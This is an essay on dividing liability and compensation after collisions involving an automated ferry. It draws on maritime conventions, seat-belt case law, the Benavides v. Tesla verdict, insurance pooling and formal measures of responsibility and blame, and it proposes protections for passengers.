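Suppose the example ferry collides with a motorboat, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the ferry and 20% on the motorboat. (The shares of fault in this and later ferry examples are illustrative.) A passenger's injury costs her €100,000, and she also loses a €1,000 laptop. She can claim the whole €100,000 from the motorboat's owner, who can then recover €80,000 from the ferry's owner. The motorboat's owner owes her only €200 for the laptop.

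When a court sets these shares, it has to consider how far each vessel's fault caused the collision and how blameworthy each vessel was. According to Teare, in *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels*, English courts long looked only at causation, and established in the mid-1960s that blameworthiness counts as well. A US appeal court interpreted article 4 in the same way, as UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention* records. Even a vessel that was badly at fault is not liable for a loss to which its fault did not contribute. Irish Statute Book's *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911* (1911), a national law that applies the convention's rule, makes this explicit.

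Article 4 divides losses between vessels, so passengers have no share under it. Under article 5, a vessel is liable even if the collision was the fault of a pilot it was legally required to take on board. A passenger who can only stop the vessel has less control than a pilot who directs its steering, so it is hard to see why the passenger should relieve the vessel of liability when the pilot does not.

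Dividing responsibility by fault works badly when nobody can identify a fault. Under article 2, if a collision is accidental or its cause remains in doubt, those who suffer the damage bear the loss. Article 6 also abolishes legal presumptions of fault they could otherwise rely on. If a ferry hit a kayak because of an unexplained software failure, these rules could leave the kayaker without compensation.

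The convention might not cover that accident, because it applies only if at least one vessel is sea-going, and it leaves purely domestic cases to national law. But most maritime nations have adopted its general rules, according to Rares in *The Collision Convention 1910*.

### When the injured passenger was careless

A passenger's carelessness matters most when the passenger is claiming compensation. *Provisions of the Athens Convention Relating to the Carriage of Passengers* (2009) reproduces article 6 of the Athens Convention, the main treaty on injuries to ship passengers. Under this article, the court may relieve the carrier of some or all of its liability if the carrier proves that the passenger's fault or neglect caused or contributed to the injury. Passengers do not have to prove that they behaved sensibly, and the court's national law determines how far the carrier's liability is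 reduced.

The carrier often has to pay without proof of fault. *Regulation (EC) No 392/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), in article 3, makes it liable for death or injury in a "shipping incident" up to 250,000 units of account per passenger, or roughly €300,000. Shipping incidents include collisions, fires and defects in the ship. The carrier is exempt in a few cases, such as acts of war. A passenger who simply slips on deck has to prove that the carrier was at fault.

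On a self-steering ferry, it would be hard to tell an ordinary fall from one caused by a defect in the ship. If a faulty sensor makes the ferry brake and a passenger falls, as one did on the Ohio shuttle, the passenger might not have to prove fault, because the convention counts a malfunction in equipment used for safe navigation as a defect in the ship.

#### The seat-belt reductions

English courts use fixed reductions for one common kind of carelessness. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a negligent motorist hit the car of a driver who was not wearing a seat belt. The Court of Appeal distinguished between the cause of the accident, which was the other motorist's bad driving, and the causes of the injuries, which included the unworn belt. Lord Denning suggested these reductions in damages:

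- 25% if a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether
- 15% if it would have made them a good deal less severe
- nothing if it would have made no difference.

Mr Froom would have broken his finger even with a belt on, so the court reduced his damages by 20% overall. Denning wanted to spare the parties an expensive argument about how blameworthy each was. The reductions also protect careless people, because someone whose only fault was not wearing a belt normally keeps at least three-quarters of the damages.

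A court could treat a ferry passenger similarly. Suppose a loudspeaker asks everyone to sit down before docking, but one passenger stays standing to take a photograph, falls and breaks his wrist. If his loss is €20,000 and sitting down would have prevented the injury, a 25% reduction leaves him €15,000. If sitting down would only have made the injury less severe, a 15% reduction leaves him €17,000. He should receive the full amount if there was no free seat or he could not understand the announcement.

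The seat-belt figures are a poor model for a passenger who fails to press a stop button. People have time to put on a belt and don't need to judge any particular danger, and failing to wear one reduces only their own compensation. A stop button mainly protects others, and the passenger may have only a few seconds to decide whether to press it. Making that passenger pay part of a kayaker's loss would go well beyond *Froom*.

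### Why a driver's share is no guide to a passenger's

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Florida divided responsibility for a crash between the driver and the maker of a partly automated car. The crash, in Key Largo, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on the driver, George McGee.

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are not divided by fault. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

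Tesla has appealed, so the percentages could still change. In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had enough evidence to find that "Autopilot" misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

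Even if the verdict stands, it is no reason to assign 67% of the responsibility to someone who only rides in an automated vehicle. McGee had a steering wheel, a brake and a driver's duty to watch the road. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he chose to look for his phone. A ferry passenger is more like someone asleep in McGee's back seat, and the jury would have had no reason to assign that person any responsibility.

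The ferry's closest equivalent to McGee, the Tesla driver, is the remote operator. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". A ferry company could not make that argument about an operator it employs, because employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If a court assigned 67% of the responsibility for a collision to the operator and 33% to the company's equipment, the company would owe the kayaker the full damages.

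### Spreading the cost through fares

Pooling starts from the expected cost of accidents. Suppose a type of ferry causes losses of €500,000 for every 2 million passenger trips. The cost per trip is:

€500,000 / 2,000,000 = €0.25

If every fare includes 25 cents for a compensation fund, the fund can pay injured people without anyone having to decide whether a passenger did wrong, and lucky and unlucky passengers contribute the same amount.

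A small company could not run such a fund alone. Suppose each of the operator's three ferries makes 20 crossings a day with an average of six passengers. That is about 131,000 passengers a year, so the 25-cent charge brings in about €33,000. After two years the fund would hold about €66,000, far too little to cover a €500,000 accident. The company therefore needs an insurer, or a pool that includes many other ferries. The premium would be higher than 25 cents per passenger, since the insurer has its own costs and needs a margin for bad years.

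A charge per passenger doesn't match the risk exactly. A ferry carrying two people late at night may be as dangerous to a kayaker as one carrying 12, but it collects €0.50 instead of €3. Charging the company €1.50 per crossing would raise the same amount if crossings averaged six passengers, and would reflect the risk to people outside the ferry more closely. The company could still recover the money through its fares.

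Pooling's main weakness is that it could remove the reason to be careful. If every company paid 25 cents a trip regardless of its record, a company that saved money on cameras would leave the others to pay for the resulting collisions. Insurers can counter this by charging a company with twice the expected losses 50 cents, so that it has to charge more than its competitors or accept a smaller profit. Passengers have no such influence over the ferry's safety, so the charge should be part of the ordinary fare rather than a separate item that suggests they have done something wrong.

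### Scoring how much an omission mattered

Computer scientists have proposed another way to express responsibility as a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act, or a failure to act, came to deciding an outcome. If it was not a cause at all, it scores 0. If it was a cause, the score is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would have depended on this act. If a candidate wins an 11-voter election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before one more could matter, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

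Suppose two people on the ferry each have a stop control, neither presses it, and the ferry hits a kayak. If either control alone would have stopped the ferry, each omission scores 1. If the ferry would have stopped only when both people pressed, one person's press would have made a difference only if the other person had pressed too, so k is 1 and each omission scores 1/2.

#### Why the scores are not shares of a bill

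Unlike shares of a bill, these scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. They add up to 2 when either person could have stopped the ferry, and to 6 in the close election, because each score measures how much difference one person could have made, given what everyone else did.

Scaling the scores down until they add up to 100% would not help either. Suppose the operator and each of the 12 passengers could have stopped the ferry, but none did. All 13 omissions score 1. If a court divided a €130,000 loss in proportion to the scores, each person would owe €10,000. The passengers would together owe €120,000, or 92% of the loss, and a passenger who slept through the crossing would owe as much as the operator, whose job was to watch.

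The scores also leave out much of what matters to a court. By design, they exclude a person's intentions and the alternative actions the person could have taken, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements. The scores depend on how an expert models the events. In one example, Suzy and another child throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone shatters it first. Her score is 1/2 in a simple model and 1 in a more detailed one. A company's expert could therefore choose a model that favoured the company.

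Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses refining the analysis to account for what is normal, because normality affects what people regard as a cause. It is normal for a passenger to read during a crossing, but abnormal for an operator to leave a moving ferry unwatched. The refinement brings the analysis closer to ordinary judgement, but someone still has to decide what counts as normal.

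#### Taking account of what the person knew

Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame", which averages a person's responsibility score over the situations the person thought possible beforehand. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. The marksmen know that only one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility score of 1 and the others score 0. But if each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

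Suppose a ferry passenger notices a kayak and thinks there is a 95% chance that the ferry will avoid it, a 4% chance that only pressing stop will prevent a collision, and a 1% chance that it is already too late. Not pressing scores 1 only in the middle case, so the passenger's degree of blame is:

0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.04

An operator who saw that the software had missed the kayak, and knew there was time to stop, would have a degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may also consider what a person should have known. That could raise the degree of blame for an operator who ignored a warning on her screen, but an untrained passenger could not be expected to know much.

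Engineers can use the responsibility score to test how well a design tolerates failures, which is safer than using it in court. Suppose the ferry stops for a kayak after its sensors, the operator and an attendant each give a stop command, and any one command would have been enough. Each scores 1/3 for the safe outcome, so the ferry could have lost any two of the three and still stopped. If one of them had scored 1, its failure alone would have led to a collision.

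### Three ferry accidents

In each of these accidents, the ferry hits a grey kayak and the kayaker's injuries cost €100,000.

#### A passenger blocks the stop control

A woman on a ferry sees a kayak 40 metres ahead, shouts a warning and reaches for the emergency stop. Another passenger holds its cover shut because he thinks this is funny. The ferry needs 21 metres to stop, so she would have stopped it in time.

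A court might assign 30% of the fault to the passenger and 70% to the company, whose cameras missed the kayak and whose operator was watching another ferry. Under a rule like the convention's for injuries, the kayaker could claim the full €100,000 from the company, which could then try to recover €30,000 from the passenger.

If a passenger prevents someone from using a control, his share of responsibility for a collision depends on whether that made a difference. If the other person could easily have used another control in time, he behaved just as badly but contributed little or nothing to the collision. The company could ban him from the ferry, but it shouldn't be able to charge him for part of the damage. A passenger whose suitcase happened to be in front of the control is less to blame, because the company should have kept that space clear.

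#### A passenger fails to press it

A passenger reading beside the stop button sees a kayak ahead and assumes that the ferry will steer around it, as it usually does. If the ferry hits it, his share of responsibility should be zero, because he never agreed to keep watch and the ferry's log would show only that nobody pressed the button, not what he understood.

A passenger who admitted deliberately letting the ferry crush a swimmer might owe the swimmer money, but only if the country's law recognised a duty to help.

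#### No passenger could have known

The ferry crosses at night with the cabin lights on, so the passengers cannot see the unlit kayak through the windows. The software has failed in a way that neither the company nor its suppliers could have foreseen. The passengers' share is again zero, but if responsibility is divided by fault, the kayaker may have no one to claim from. A pool would still pay, provided the policy covered accidents without fault.

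The table compares how the methods apply to the passenger who held the cover, the reader, and any passenger on the night crossing. The shares of fault and degrees of blame are illustrative.

| | Blocks the control | Fails to press | Could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss by fault | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Contribution to the pool | €0.25 in the fare | €0.25 in the fare | €0.25 in the fare |
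| Possible further bill | €30,000 | None | None |

The responsibility score is the same in every column because the ferry would have stopped if any of these passengers had acted differently. The score therefore can't be used to tell a cruel joke from an ordinary evening crossing, but the degree of blame can. A degree of blame of 0.9 does not mean that the passenger who held the cover should pay 90% of the loss, because it does not measure the company's part in the accident.

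### Would small shares let companies shift the blame?

Small shares can add up to a large one. If a court held each of the 12 passengers 5% responsible for not pressing the button, each would owe €5,000 for a €100,000 injury. That might look modest, but together the passengers would owe 60% of the loss, and the company that equipped and staffed the ferry would owe only 40%. The company's share would fall further with each additional passenger within reach of a button.

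A company might also try to shift responsibility through its ticket conditions. The Athens Convention makes a term void if it reduces the carrier's liability for injuries or moves the burden of proof onto the passenger. British consumer law prevents a company from excluding liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

Outsourcing can let a shipowner avoid liability. Soyer and colleagues point out that under English law, a shipowner is liable to other vessels for the negligence of its employees but not for that of independent contractors. The owner is therefore liable if a crew member fails to keep a proper lookout, but may owe nothing if a remote operator employed by a separate control centre makes the same mistake. They call this an "indefensible anomaly" and would make the owner liable for the control centre's staff, with the two companies able to recover contributions from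 each other.

This would treat the remote operator much as article 5 of the 1910 convention treats a compulsory pilot. It would also help the kayaker, who would no longer have to work out which company employed the operator.

### Would injured people receive too little?

Dividing compensation by fault can leave an injured passenger short of money. If the loss is €400,000, a 25% reduction takes away €100,000 that the passenger may need for years of care. The reduction may fairly reflect the passenger's carelessness, but it doesn't lower the cost of their care.

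Dividing fault can also leave injured people short when one party at fault cannot pay, because in most Florida negligence cases each defendant owes only its own share. The 67% that the jury assigned to McGee was worth about $86 million, and the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla. The convention's joint liability for injuries avoids this by making the owner of the other vessel at fault pay first and then pursue the missing share.

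Shipowners can also limit their total liability under a separate convention. They lose this right only if they personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that it would probably result. Soyer and colleagues think it would be virtually impossible to prove this after a collision caused by a software error. Software producers have no such limit and could owe more than the shipowner. Rares proposes letting people claim directly from the insurers of a wrecked, badly damaged or abandoned vessel, up to the liability limit the owner could have invoked.

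A pool can also pay too little, but passengers can make up the shortfall cheaply. If the expected loss were €1 million per 2 million trips, full compensation would cost each passenger another 25 cents.

### Three limits on what passengers pay

#### Presume that passengers are not at fault

The law could presume that a passenger is not at fault unless the company proves otherwise. The Athens Convention already requires the carrier to prove a passenger's contributory fault, and the same rule should apply when a company wants passengers to help pay for someone else's loss. The company could rarely prove that a passenger was at fault for not pressing a stop button.

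A presumption in passengers' favour would let some who behaved badly escape liability, but the injured person loses nothing if the company has to pay anyway. Without the presumption, innocent passengers might have to hire a lawyer to prove that they didn't notice a kayak.

#### Cap the share

The seat-belt reductions suggest capping any cut to a careless passenger's own compensation at 25%. A passenger who merely failed to press a button should pay nothing towards other people's losses. One who did something careless, such as leaving a suitcase in front of a control despite a clear warning, might have to contribute up to a small fixed maximum. That maximum should apply to all passengers together, or 12 small contributions could again relieve the company of most of the bill.

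A cap can gradually become the usual amount. A company that knows the limit is 25% may ask for 25% every time, so the presumption still has to come first. But having no cap can be much harsher. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries from recovering anything in negligence cases. Someone found 50% to blame can still recover half of their loss, but at 51% they receive nothing.

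The cap should not protect deliberate misuse. The passenger who held the cover shut knew that someone was trying to stop the ferry, so €30,000 is not out of proportion to what he did.

#### Make the operating company pay first

European law already requires some carriers to pay before fault is settled. When a passenger is killed or injured in a shipping incident, *Regulation (EC) No 392/2009* requires the carrier to make an advance payment within 15 days of identifying the person entitled to compensation. The payment must cover immediate economic needs, in proportion to the harm. The British version sets a minimum of £18,500 after a death. Paying is not an admission of liability, and the carrier can reclaim the money in some cases, including where it proves that the passenger was at fault.

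According to the European Parliament's summary, the regulation covers international voyages and larger domestic routes, defined by class of ship. A 12-metre ferry that never leaves its harbour would fall outside it. Lawmakers considered the effect on fares and whether carriers could get affordable insurance, according to the regulation's preamble, and these concerns apply even more to a small operator.

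A national authority could make a similar duty a condition of the example ferry's licence and extend it to kayakers and swimmers. The company's insurer would pay them promptly, as motor insurers in Britain do after a self-driving car crashes. The insurer could then recover contributions from the software supplier, the control centre or another vessel. It should be able to pursue a passenger only for deliberate misuse. If the man who held the cover had no money, the insurer would bear his €30,000 share, and the kayaker would still receive the full €100,000.
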